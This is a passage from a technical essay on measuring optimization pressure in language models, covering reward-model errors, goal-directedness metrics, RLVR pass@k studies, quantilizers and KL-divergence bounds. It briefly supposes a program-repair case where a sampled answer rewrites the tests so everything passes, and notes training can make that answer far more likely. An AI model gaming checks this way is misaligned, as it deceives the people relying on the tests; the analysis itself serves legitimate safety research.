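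To remove spurious differences in reward, Viswanathan and colleagues run the reward model repeatedly with random parts switched off, and use the variation in its scores to group answers into ties. In their tests on instruction-following and mathematics, training on the grouped scores was never significantly worse than training on the raw ones, and was often much better. Grouping makes sense if we want to rank answers by quality, but to measure how hard a policy has optimized the raw reward, we should keep the spurious differences, because the policy may have learned to exploit them.

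Pass marks and tie thresholds have to be set separately for each prompt because the spread of scores varies widely. In *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, the median gap between the best and worst scores among five answers was 17.9, with a 5th percentile of 4.9 and a 95th percentile of 38.3 across prompts. Treating answers within three points of each other as tied would erase much of the order on a prompt with a gap of 4.9, but hardly any on one with a gap of 38.3.

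### Reward models are least reliable at the top

Reward-model errors matter when we use the reward as a proxy for quality, but not when we only want to measure how strongly a policy has optimized that particular reward. The errors seem to be worst among rare, high-scoring outputs. One reason, according to Zhang and colleagues, is that a base model rarely produces excellent answers, so a reward model trained on its samples has few of them to learn from.

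In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) ran best-of-n with up to 512 answers per problem from a small instruct model and checked whether the answer the reward model scored highest was correct. On grade-school mathematics, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 samples. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Yu and colleagues explain that the reward model tracks quality on typical answers, but that a larger search finds atypical answers that score highly because of surface features such as a long, step-by-step layout.

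They therefore trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and subtracted a penalty from the reward wherever the prediction was poor. In one of their examples, a wrong answer to a problem about laundry ranked first of 1,000 by reward and 996th after the penalty. Its measured optimization fell from 10 bits under the original reward to less than 0.01 bits under the penalized one. At 512 samples, the penalized reward raised accuracy on the mathematics problems from 71.5% to 81.1%.

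The penalized score is a poor choice for measuring optimization because it penalizes answers for being unlike the model's usual ones. A policy that had found answers that were both unusual and excellent would appear to be optimizing only mildly.

The highest-scoring answers can be mostly wrong even when the scoring errors aren't heavy-tailed. Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Correct answers had higher average rewards, but the rewards of incorrect answers often had a larger variance. Suppose half of the base model's answers are correct and scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.3 for wrong ones. About two-thirds of the top 1% are then correct, but in any top fraction smaller than 1 in 2,300 (about 11 bits), most answers are wrong.

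Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks. The top-scoring eighth of answers was correct less often than the average answer in only 6 of the 65 combinations, all in code generation. This is reassuring about ordinary use, but with 32 answers per prompt, the top eighth is just four answers and begins at 3 bits, so the test can't show what happens at 10 bits.

They also found that the scoring function includes easily overlooked details, such as how the input is formatted. On 500 mathematics problems, the answers that one reward model scored in the top 1% were correct 5.4 percentage points more often than average. When they gave the reward model only the answer, the top 1% were correct 3.1 points less often than average. When they hid the question but kept the usual chat format, the top 1% were correct 4.9 points more often than average. The failure may therefore have come from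 the formatting as well as the missing question.

A second reward model is a useful check, because these models disagree a lot. Christian and colleagues used ten models to rank more than 7,000 things, people and concepts by greatness. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.55 between models, so two models disagreed on the order of roughly 22% of pairs on average. Between the models and a ranking by internet volunteers, tau averaged 0.29. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but another ranked "Sports bra" first. If the reference distribution picks items evenly, choosing "Sports bra" would count as almost 13 bits of optimization under that model.

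Benchmark results are a limited guide to which reward model to trust. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) compared reward models on cases selected because the models disagreed. Their agreement with the final judge ranged from 24.9% to 91.6%. The lowest-scoring model was one Yano and colleagues had picked from the leaders of RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark. Selecting for disagreement exaggerates how often the models err, but the result is still relevant because extreme outputs are also unusual cases. *RMGAP* (2026) found that reward models had much more trouble picking the best of several answers than choosing between two, and ranking outputs in the tail is more like picking the best of several.

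If several reward models put an output in the top thousandth, its high rank is less likely to be due to an error in just one of them. The models may still share errors, since Christian and colleagues found signs that reward models inherit biases from the base models they were built on.

### Inferring the goal from behaviour

We could try to infer the goal from what the model does instead of guessing it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes *maximum-entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), which measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by assuming that it acts at random.

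Their example is a mouse with cheese on its left or right, which moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. For each level of success that a cheese-seeker could have, they take the most random behaviour that achieves it. In a single decision, this gives action $a$ a probability proportional to $e^{\beta U(a)}$, where $U$ is the utility and $\beta$ sets how closely behaviour follows it. They then find the $\beta$ that predicts the mouse best and compare it with a coin flip:

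$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\log \pi_\beta(a) - \log \pi_{\text{random}}(a)\big].$$

The best prediction gives the mouse's choices an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for the coin flip, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has a MEG of 0.69 nats.

MEG equals the policy's KL divergence from random behaviour minus its KL divergence from the best-fitting goal-seeker, so it measures how much of the departure from randomness the goal explains. Doubling the utilities or adding a constant doesn't change MEG. Unlike a rank, MEG also stays the same when we reverse the utilities, so a mouse that always flees the cheese also gets 0.69.

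When the goal is unknown, the method searches a class of utility functions and keeps the one with the highest MEG. MacDermott and colleagues measured MEG on a small grid with a cliff, once using the true goal and once using this search. Both values fell towards zero as they made the policy more random. When they enlarged the target area, MEG for the true goal fell, because reaching an easy goal is weak evidence of goal-directedness. The value from the search stayed high because the policy went to the nearest target squares, which fitted a narrower goal very well.

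The search still requires a guess, because someone must choose which variables the utility function can depend on. If those variables leave out the system's real target, MEG can be "misleadingly low", the same problem as choosing the wrong score. If they include the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum MEG, because some utility function rewards exactly what it did. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues think it would be uninformative to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text. They mention penalizing complex utility functions as another safeguard, much like subtracting the length of a score's description.

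Computing MEG also requires running other policies in the same environment and may be intractable for large systems. For a language model, a base model would again be a better baseline than random text. The goal-seeking policies would then have the same form as the ideal solution under a KL penalty.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. A tennis player's behaviour may not show whether they want to win the match or to win it by a certain margin. If there is no cheese in the maze, every mouse has a MEG of zero, even one that is searching for cheese. And if two mice compete, each one's best move depends on the other's, which a model of a single decision-maker leaves out. They conclude that the number only shows how well a chosen formal model fits the system. That seems right, but we can still compare two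 checkpoints under the same formal model.

Uncertainty about a model's beliefs makes it even harder to infer its goals from its choices. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) observes that we can infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because we already know roughly what it wants, but a language model's goals and beliefs are often both uncertain. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore assesses an agent's behaviour against both its internal beliefs and the facts. A model that wrongly believes a grader rewards length may write the longest answers it can, and it will look like a mild optimizer by the grader's actual scores.

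## How far into the base model's tail does reinforcement learning move a model?

Researchers who study reasoning models have already compared many trained models with their base models in a way that amounts to ranking. They want to know whether reinforcement learning teaches a language model to solve new problems or only makes it more likely to give solutions that its base model already finds occasionally. They study *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer, for example by comparing it with a known solution or running tests on code, and the model earns a reward only if the answer passes.

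Correctness is a pass/fail score, so the number of bits for a correct answer depends only on how often the base model solves the problem. If the base model succeeds once in 256 tries, a correct answer counts as 8 bits and a wrong answer as zero. A trained model that always solves the problem then averages 8 bits, and one that solves it half the time averages 4.

### Pass@k as a measure of rank

The usual statistic is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, then

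$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems. Since nobody knows $p$, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, draw $n$ samples per problem, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, count the $c$ correct ones, and use a standard unbiased estimate:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

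The ratio is the share of all groups of $k$ samples from the $n$ that contain no correct answer. With one correct answer in 256 samples, the estimate of pass@128 is 0.5, because half of the groups of 128 include that answer. Putting 1/256 into the first formula would give 0.39, and that formula's estimates are too low on average.

The same counts tell us how many bits a correct answer is worth:

| Base model's record on one problem | Bits for a correct answer |
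|---|---|
| 14 correct in 128 | 3.2 (95% interval 2.5 to 4.0) |
| 1 correct in 256 | 8.0 (5.5 to 13.3) |
| None in 256 | at least 6.4 |
| None in 1,024 | at least 8.4 |
| None in 16,384 | at least 12.4 |

As with any pass mark, the base model's success rate on a problem limits how many bits training can add. If the base model never solves the problem in any feasible number of samples, we can only put a lower bound on that limit.

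A base model's success rate on a problem is almost never exactly zero. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that language models normally give every token some probability, so they can produce any finite answer. But Yue and colleagues, like several later researchers, use a sampling setting that drops the least likely tokens at each step. An answer that needs one of those tokens can't be sampled under that setting, so its bit count there is infinite, even though it is finite under the model's full distribution.

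We can also estimate an equivalent $n$ from pass@k by finding the $k$ at which the base model matches the trained model's accuracy on one try. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter base model solved 10.3% of 120 problems from AIME, an American high-school math competition, in one try and 20.8% in four. The trained model solved 19.8% in one try, so one of its answers was about as good as almost four from the base model, assuming that a checker picks out the correct one.

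### The claim that base models catch up

Yue and colleagues compared released RLVR models with the base models they were trained from. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.1 model on six mathematics benchmarks, and other models on code and image-based problems, drawing up to 1,024 samples per problem. The trained models did better with few samples, but the base models generally overtook them within tens or hundreds of samples. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points with 128 samples per problem. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, including all 19 that its trained version solved.

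They concluded that RLVR makes a model's existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. A distilled model, trained on a stronger model's answers, did better than the base model at every $k$. The base model also assigned fairly high probability to the RLVR-trained model's responses, but they checked this on only two problems.

The paper's results are less uniform than its conclusion. After training with each of six algorithms, Qwen2.5-7B scored between 96.4% and 97.4% at $k = 256$ on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, slightly above the base model's 96.2%. On harder problems, longer training did show the trade-off the paper describes. Between steps 150 and 450, single-try accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell from 66.3% to 64.3%.

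In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Chen Yang (2026) retested nine public RLVR models and found clear statistical support for a crossing in only one. That support disappeared after correcting for multiple tests. Estimates at neighbouring values of $k$ reuse the same samples, so two curves can easily cross by chance.

Whether the curves crossed also depended on the limit on response length. They crossed at 32,000 tokens but not at 8,000, where one base model ran out of room on 30.6% of its responses, compared with 12.2% for its trained version. Unfinished responses also affect measurements in bits. One small base model failed to finish 78% of its responses, so if unfinished responses are never correct, about 2.2 of the bits in every correct answer come from finishing the response.

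On 1,060 new competition problems with the longer limit, two trained models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model at somewhere between 11 and 63 samples per problem. Two models with 7 billion parameters showed no clear loss. The smaller models' losses came from about 3% of the problems, which the base model solved at least once in 128 tries and the trained model never solved. Training also affected problems unevenly, which the averages hide. The base model solved each of two AIME problems 14 times in 128, but one trained model solved the first 105 times and never solved the second, so it averaged 2.6 bits of optimization on the first and none on the second.

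### Does longer training add new solutions?

The trained model in that example came from ProRL, a 2025 training project at NVIDIA. Its developers suspected that earlier training had been too short and too narrow, so they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer, across several domains, and periodically reset its reference model. They reported that this expanded the set of problems the model could solve, especially where the starting model was weak.

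Wu and colleagues, who include four of ProRL's authors, tested this with up to 8,192 samples per mathematics problem and up to 16,384 per puzzle. ProRL's second version solved 48 problems that the starting model never solved, 39 of them outside mathematics, but failed to solve 175 that the starting model could. On a hard graph-colouring task, the first version raised single-try accuracy from 12% to 96%, but both it and the starting model reached 100% with 2,048 tries. On three other kinds of puzzle, the first version kept its lead at the largest number of samples tested.

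The losses matter when we ask whether training widened the model's overall coverage. They don't cancel the gains when we measure bits, because an answer that the starting model didn't produce in thousands of samples ranks very high regardless of what the trained model has lost elsewhere.

Still, ProRL's gains have not extended well to the most difficult mathematics. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) selected problems that common open models of up to 8 billion parameters failed to solve in 1,024 tries, and ProRL's model also did poorly on them with 1,024 tries. Choosing problems that base models fail favours the trained model, so its poor result is more telling. But the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning had reached its limit. ProRL's progress levelled off after about 3,000 training steps, and *BroRL* (2025) got past this plateau by drawing 512 samples per problem instead of 16. The average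 mathematics score rose from 61.69 to 62.85, compared with 62.02 when training continued with 16 samples.

### Are the base model's successes lucky guesses?

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that pass@k therefore gives base models too much credit. They counted a correct answer only if its reasoning also passed a check by another language model. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model on AIME 2024 and 2025 up to $k = 1{,}024$. On two easier benchmarks the advantage was less clear, and on Minerva there was none.

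Guessing can't fully explain the base models' correct answers. Yue and colleagues read the successful solutions to the hardest grade-school problems that each model could solve, and found sound reasoning for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. On the hardest AIME problems, they found sound reasoning for 5 of the base model's 6 and 4 of the trained model's 6. They also saw base models catch up with trained models on programming tasks, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

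Wen and colleagues in effect change the scoring function by requiring sound reasoning as well as a correct answer. Suppose the base model reaches the right answer once in 64 tries, but only one in 16 of those successes has sound reasoning. A correct answer then counts as 6 bits, and a correct answer with sound reasoning counts as 10. A trained model that always reasons soundly gets the 10 bits only if the score checks the reasoning.

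### Similar gains without training

If RLVR only makes the base model's likely answers more likely, a different way of sampling from the base model should be able to produce the same effect. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) raises the base model's probability of each whole answer to the fourth power, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. An answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. The method uses no reward or checker.

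Lowering the temperature sharpens the probabilities one token at a time, which isn't equivalent to sharpening the probabilities of whole answers. For example, suppose one answer starts with A and has probability 0.4, while three answers start with B and have probability 0.2 each. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers favours A, by 0.16 to 0.12. Squaring the probabilities of the first token favours B, by 0.36 to 0.16.

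Karan and Du approximate the sharpened distribution because nobody can list all the possible answers. In their method, the model writes part of an answer, then rewrites everything after a random point in it. The algorithm accepts or rejects the new version based on how probable both versions are. Repeating this takes about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Power-SMC* (2026) reaches comparable accuracy 7 to 40 times faster.

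Their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B come close to those of GRPO, a standard RLVR algorithm, which they trained on mathematics problems:

| Benchmark | Base model | Low temperature | Sharpened sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| GPQA (science) | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |

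Much of the improvement comes from lowering the temperature alone. On MATH500, sharpened sampling recovers 87% of GRPO's gain over the base model, but only 61% of GRPO's gain over low-temperature sampling.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues also sharpened the base model with a low temperature. Across three pairs of models, this recovered between 18% and 27% of training's gain on MATH500, but it gave no consistent improvement on AIME. They then generated answers with the base model but substituted the trained model's top token wherever the two models' top tokens differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain on AIME. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, recovered 35% by itself. Most of the gain on hard problems therefore comes from changing a few tokens, not from sharpening.

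Sharpening also shows that a policy can score highly on correctness without being optimized for it. If the reward is the logarithm of an answer's probability under the base model, the optimal policy under a KL penalty with $\beta = 1/3$ is the one that raises the base model's probabilities to the fourth power and renormalizes them. This policy is optimized for probability under the base model, and its accuracy improves because more probable answers are more often correct.

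### Where the dispute stands

The answer now seems to depend on the model, the task and the training. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Shan Yang (2026) compared 20 released RLVR models with their starting models, which had already learned to reason at length. Most of the gains came from finishing within the token limit or from solving familiar problems more reliably. Newly solved problems added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four physics and mathematics sets. Yang counted a solved problem as new if the starting model had finished eight tries and got them all wrong, which is a weak test. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, just 3.5% still counted as new after Yang resampled the models or read their solutions.

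The clearest counterexample comes from training a model to write formal specifications of what programs should do. In *AuXSpec* (2026), the trained model solved 96.3% of the problems within 256 tries, compared with 85.7% for its starting model. It solved 33 problems that the starting model didn't, and failed only one that the starting model solved. Chance could explain some of the 33, but is unlikely to produce such a lopsided result. These gains are over a starting model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, not over a base model.

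Through training, a model can also gain the ability to solve some problems and lose the ability to solve others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems during training and found both effects, with the losses increasingly hiding the gains. Restricting training to the problems with the lowest success rate raised pass@256 above the base model's. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to borderline problems, where training can commit the model to a wrong approach before it has sampled a rare correct one.

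*AuXSpec*'s trained model was ahead of its base model at every $k$ up to 256, contrary to the argument in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) that every gain on the first try reduces coverage at large $k$. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) also report that training a small model on grade-school mathematics raised its accuracy from 58.0% to 61.3% on the first try and from 94.5% to 96.9% within 256 tries. They interpret this as sharpening, because the model could already solve almost all the problems.

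Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a long solution falls exponentially with the number of steps. If a solution has ten steps and the base model gets each right half the time, it completes the solution once in 1,024 tries. Training that raises the success rate on each step to 95% raises the rate for the whole solution to 60%. With 40 steps, the base model would succeed about once in a trillion tries and the trained model 13% of the time. The base model already got each step right half the time, but no feasible amount of sampling would have found the whole solution. Measured against the base model, a correct 40-step solution represents 40 bits of optimization, whether or not we call the ability new.

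All of these results come from models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they don't set a limit on larger models or on ones with much more reinforcement learning.

### Within the base model's reach is not the same as mild

A model that only gives answers its base model sometimes gives can still be a strong optimizer. The base model limits which answers are available, but how mildly the model optimizes depends on how it chooses among them.

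Suppose we ask a base model to repair a program, and score each attempt by the tests it passes and how fast the program runs. Out of 1,000 samples, 900 fail, 99 repair the program properly, and one gets the highest score by rewriting the tests so that everything passes instantly. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ would choose that last sample 1% of the time. A model trained to choose it every time would be a maximizer with about 10 bits of optimization. Training can therefore make a harmful answer a thousand times more likely, even when the base model can already produce it in $k = 1{,}000$ samples.

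The opposite inference also fails. A model that reliably completes the 40-step solution may simply be competent, and its answer scores many bits because the base model is bad at the task.

The models that Yue and colleagues trained were far from maximizing correctness. With the six algorithms, they solved between 23.8% and 28.1% of a held-out set on the first try, while the base model solved 69.1% within 256 tries. But a model with low accuracy can still have moved far from the base model. When Chen Yang trained a small model with GRPO, the average number of different answers per problem fell from 18.2 to about 4, and the most common answer's share rose from 51% to around 84%. On problems that the trained models no longer solved, they often gave the same wrong answer in more than half of their responses. Ranking by correctness gives those responses zero bits, the same as random mistakes.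 We have to compare a model's answer probabilities with the base model's to detect how strongly training has concentrated its responses on one answer.

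## What does KL divergence say about rank?

We can compute a policy's KL divergence from its reference without choosing a score. The divergence still limits how highly the policy's outputs can rank on any score, because a policy can only move its outputs towards the top of the reference distribution by changing their probabilities. For quantilizers and best-of-n, we can compute the divergence from the ranks alone.

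### Quantilizers and best-of-n

A quantilizer makes every output in the top fraction $q$ exactly $1/q$ times as likely as the reference does, and never produces the rest. The logarithm of the density ratio is therefore the same for everything it produces, and the average is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{quantilizer} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \log\frac{1}{q}.$$

With $q = 0.01$, the quantilizer's KL divergence is 4.6 nats, or 6.6 bits. (It is slightly lower if a single output straddles the edge of the top fraction.) Its outputs have an average rank of 8.1 bits. A quantilizer's divergence equals its average rank minus 1.44 bits, which is the average rank of a policy that copies the reference.

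One way to build a quantilizer is to sample from the reference until a sample's score reaches a threshold. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that we can then estimate the divergence without knowing any probabilities. If the $M$th sample is the first to reach the threshold, then $1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac{1}{M-1}$ is an unbiased estimate of the divergence in nats.

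For best-of-n, recall that the winner's quantile $u$ has density $nu^{n-1}$. A reference sample's quantile has density 1, so $nu^{n-1}$ is also the density ratio. Its logarithm is $\ln n + (n-1)\ln u$, and the average of $\ln u$ is $-1/n$, which gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{best-of-}n \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Best-of-100 has a KL divergence of 3.6 nats, or 5.2 bits, from the reference. A quantilizer with the same average quantile has $q = 2/101$ and a divergence of 3.9 nats. Best-of-100 therefore stays a little closer to the reference, but it always needs 100 samples, while the threshold method needs about 50 on average.

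The derivation assumes that no two outputs tie and that each output has a negligible probability. Researchers long used the formula as an equality without checking this. For example, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used it to put best-of-1,000 at about 6 nats and best-of-60,000 at about 10. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is only an upper bound. If the reference has two equally likely outputs, the KL divergence can't exceed $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, which is its value when the better output is always picked, but the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases.

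They also showed that if no output has a probability above $\delta$, the formula overstates the divergence by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. With $n = 100$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, the error is at most 0.02 nats. For the question "What is the capital of France?", where a few answers have most of the probability, the formula was already quite inaccurate at $n = 20$.

Ties have a similar effect. With a pass/fail score and a base model that passes 30% of the time, the KL divergence of best-of-n with random tie-breaking never exceeds $\ln(1/0.3)$, or 1.2 nats. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves that the formula is still an upper bound when outputs share a score. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) still uses the formula as the conventional measure of optimization pressure, with $n$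 up to 8,192. This causes little error for long replies with finely graded scores, and where the formula is wrong, it overstates best-of-n's distance from the reference.

### A ceiling on movement in score

Suppose we sort all possible outputs into groups that have the same score. A policy can differ from the reference in how often it picks each group, and in which outputs it picks within a group. The KL divergence is the sum of these two differences:

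$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{outputs}) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{scores}) + \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{outputs with score } s)\big].$$

Neither term can be negative, so the divergence between the score distributions can't exceed the divergence between the full output distributions. This is a case of the *data-processing inequality*: processing samples from two distributions in the same way, here by replacing each output with its score, can't make the distributions easier to tell apart.

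KL divergence therefore limits how far a policy can move from its base model on any score. Suppose the base model solves a problem once in 256 tries. A policy that always solves it must have a divergence of at least 8 bits, whatever else training changed, and one that solves it half the time must have at least 3.0 bits.

The same inequality limits the average rank. If scores don't tie, minus the natural logarithm of a reference sample's tail fraction follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. Among all distributions with a higher mean $m$, the closest to this one in KL divergence is the exponential distribution with mean $m$. A policy whose average rank is $m$ nats must therefore satisfy

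$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \ge m - 1 - \ln m.$$

A policy with a divergence of 4.6 nats can't average more than 7.6 nats, or 11.0 bits, on any score.

KL divergence gives no matching lower bound on how high a policy's outputs rank. Suppose the base model uses British spelling in one reply out of 100, and a policy uses it every time but is otherwise unchanged. The policy's divergence is 4.6 nats, the same as for a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$, but on any score that ignores spelling its outputs rank no higher than the base model's. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can diverge in ways that don't affect the score, and they found that reinforcement learning produced far more divergence than best-of-n for similar gains. They concluded that KL divergence shouldn't be used to compare the amount of optimization between different methods.

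Divergence and rank correspond closely only when the density ratio depends on nothing but the score, as it does for a quantilizer.

### The largest possible gain in average score

The ceiling also limits how much a policy can raise its average score. We can derive this limit using the optimal policy under a KL penalty, the *exponentially tilted* policy $\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{t\,s(y)}$.

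Take any policy $\pi$ with divergence $K$ from the reference, and let $\Delta$ be the amount by which its average score exceeds the reference's average, $\mu$. Writing out its divergence from the tilted policy gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t) = K - t\Delta + \ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{t(s-\mu)}\big].$$

The left side can't be negative. If the reference's scores follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the last term is $t^2\sigma^2/2$, so

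$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

This holds for every positive $t$. The right side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it becomes

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2K},$$

with $K$ in nats. Aouad and colleagues reach the same bound by a similar route.

Suppose a base model's replies average 50 points with a standard deviation of 10. A policy with a divergence of 2 nats can raise that average by at most $10\sqrt{4} = 20$ points. Best-of-19 has a divergence of almost exactly 2 nats and gains 18.4 points, while a quantilizer with the same divergence ($q = 0.135$) gains 16.1. Doubling the limit to 40 points requires 8 nats, four times the divergence.

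Only the tilted policy reaches the limit, because the divergence on the left is zero only when $\pi$ and $\pi_t$ are identical. By the same equation, the tilted policy is also the optimum of KL-penalized reinforcement learning, where the objective is to maximize $\Delta - \beta K$. With $t = 1/\beta$, this equals a constant minus $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t)$, so the objective is largest when $\pi = \pi_t$. Best-of-n is a tilted policy too, at least when outputs are numerous and don't tie. Sessa and colleagues show that it is the optimum when the reward is $\ln u$ and the penalty strength is $\beta = 1/(n-1)$.

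The bound depends on the tail of the reference's scores. Mroueh proves it for any scores whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, with $\sigma$ suitably defined, and notes that no training algorithm can beat it. For a class of somewhat heavier tails, the bound becomes $\sigma\sqrt{2K} + cK$, where $c$ depends on the tail. The second term dominates at large divergences, so doubling a large divergence can nearly double the gain.

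### Three policies with the same divergence

Even when the divergence comes entirely from a shift in scores, its size doesn't show how that shift is spread over the outputs. Each policy below has a divergence of 4.6 nats from a reference whose scores are normally distributed. The mixture samples from the reference 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random from a tiny, top-scoring fraction of it.

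| | Quantilizer (q = 0.01) | Tilted policy | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank (bits) | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.6 |
| Median rank (bits) | 7.6 | 9.7 | 1.2 |
| Share of outputs in the reference's top 1% | 100% | 76% | 11% |
| Gain in average score (standard deviations) | 2.7 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Largest density ratio | 100 | no limit | 2.6 × 10²⁰ |

For the mixture to reach a KL divergence of 4.6 nats, its extreme outputs must come from the top $4 \times 10^{-22}$ of the reference distribution, which corresponds to at least 71 bits of optimization. These outputs have a log density ratio of 47 nats, but they make up only a tenth of all outputs, so they add 4.7 nats to the average. The ordinary outputs are each slightly less likely than under the reference distribution, which subtracts 0.1 nats.

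The divergence alone doesn't distinguish these policies, which matters for safety if the rare extreme outputs are the harmful ones. The log density ratios of individual outputs do distinguish them. The ratio is 4.6 nats for every output of the quantilizer, varies around 4.6 with a standard deviation of 3.0 for the tilted policy, and is either −0.1 or 47 for the mixture. The whole distribution of these ratios is therefore worth recording, and anyone computing the divergence from samples already has it.

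### A quantilizer as an optimizer with n bits of output

A quantilizer with $q = 2^{-n}$ has a divergence of $n$ bits. *Quantilizer ≡ Optimizer with a Bounded Amount of Output*, a 2021 GreaterWrong post by itaibn0, argues that it also performs about as well as a perfect optimizer that has to describe its strategy in $n$ bits, meaning that either one can match the other if it gets a constant $c$ extra bits, however large $n$ is.

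The quantilizer can do at least as well as the best strategy with a description of at most $n$ bits, provided the reference gives every such strategy a probability of at least $2^{-(n+c)}$. That strategy and everything better than it then make up at least the top $2^{-(n+c)}$ of the distribution, so a quantilizer with $q = 2^{-(n+c)}$ never picks anything worse.

The optimizer can use a pseudorandom generator, a program that turns the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on into what look like random samples from the reference. About one sample in $2^n$ falls in the top $2^{-n}$. The chance that none of the first $8 \times 2^n$ samples does is about $e^{-8}$, or 0.03%. If one does, identifying it takes at most $n + 3$ bits, plus a fixed number of bits to describe the generator. A perfect optimizer with that many bits can therefore choose a strategy at least as good as that sample.

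The post concludes that quantilizers fail as a safety proposal, because MIRI had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its output and was not satisfied. But the first half of the argument assumes that every strategy with a short description is reasonably likely under the reference. That is plausible if the reference picks random programs, but not if it imitates people, who may almost never try some strategies that can be described in one sentence. An optimizer with $n$ bits could choose such a strategy, while a quantilizer with $q = 2^{-n}$ almost never would. The second half assumes only that the optimizer can sample from the reference, although the "fixed number" of bits is enormous if the optimizer has to describe a whole language model.

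How much $n$ bits can achieve also depends on the reference. If people steering a robot with a joystick make coffee half the time, a quantilizer with $q = 1/4$ over their actions uses 2 bits and always makes coffee. With random motor commands as the reference, a quantilizer using 2 bits would almost never make coffee.

### Estimating the divergence from samples

Like tail fractions, a language model's divergence has to come from samples. The usual method is to sample outputs from the policy, compute each output's probability under both models, and average a function of the ratio $r = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three such functions on pairs of normal distributions with known divergences. The table gives the standard deviation of a single-sample estimate as a multiple of the true divergence:

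| Estimator | Formula | True value 0.005 nats | True value 0.5 nats | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −ln r | 20 | 2 | none |
| k2 | ½(ln r)² | 1.42 | 1.73 | 0.2%, then 25% |
| k3 | r − 1 − ln r | 1.42 | 1.7 | none |

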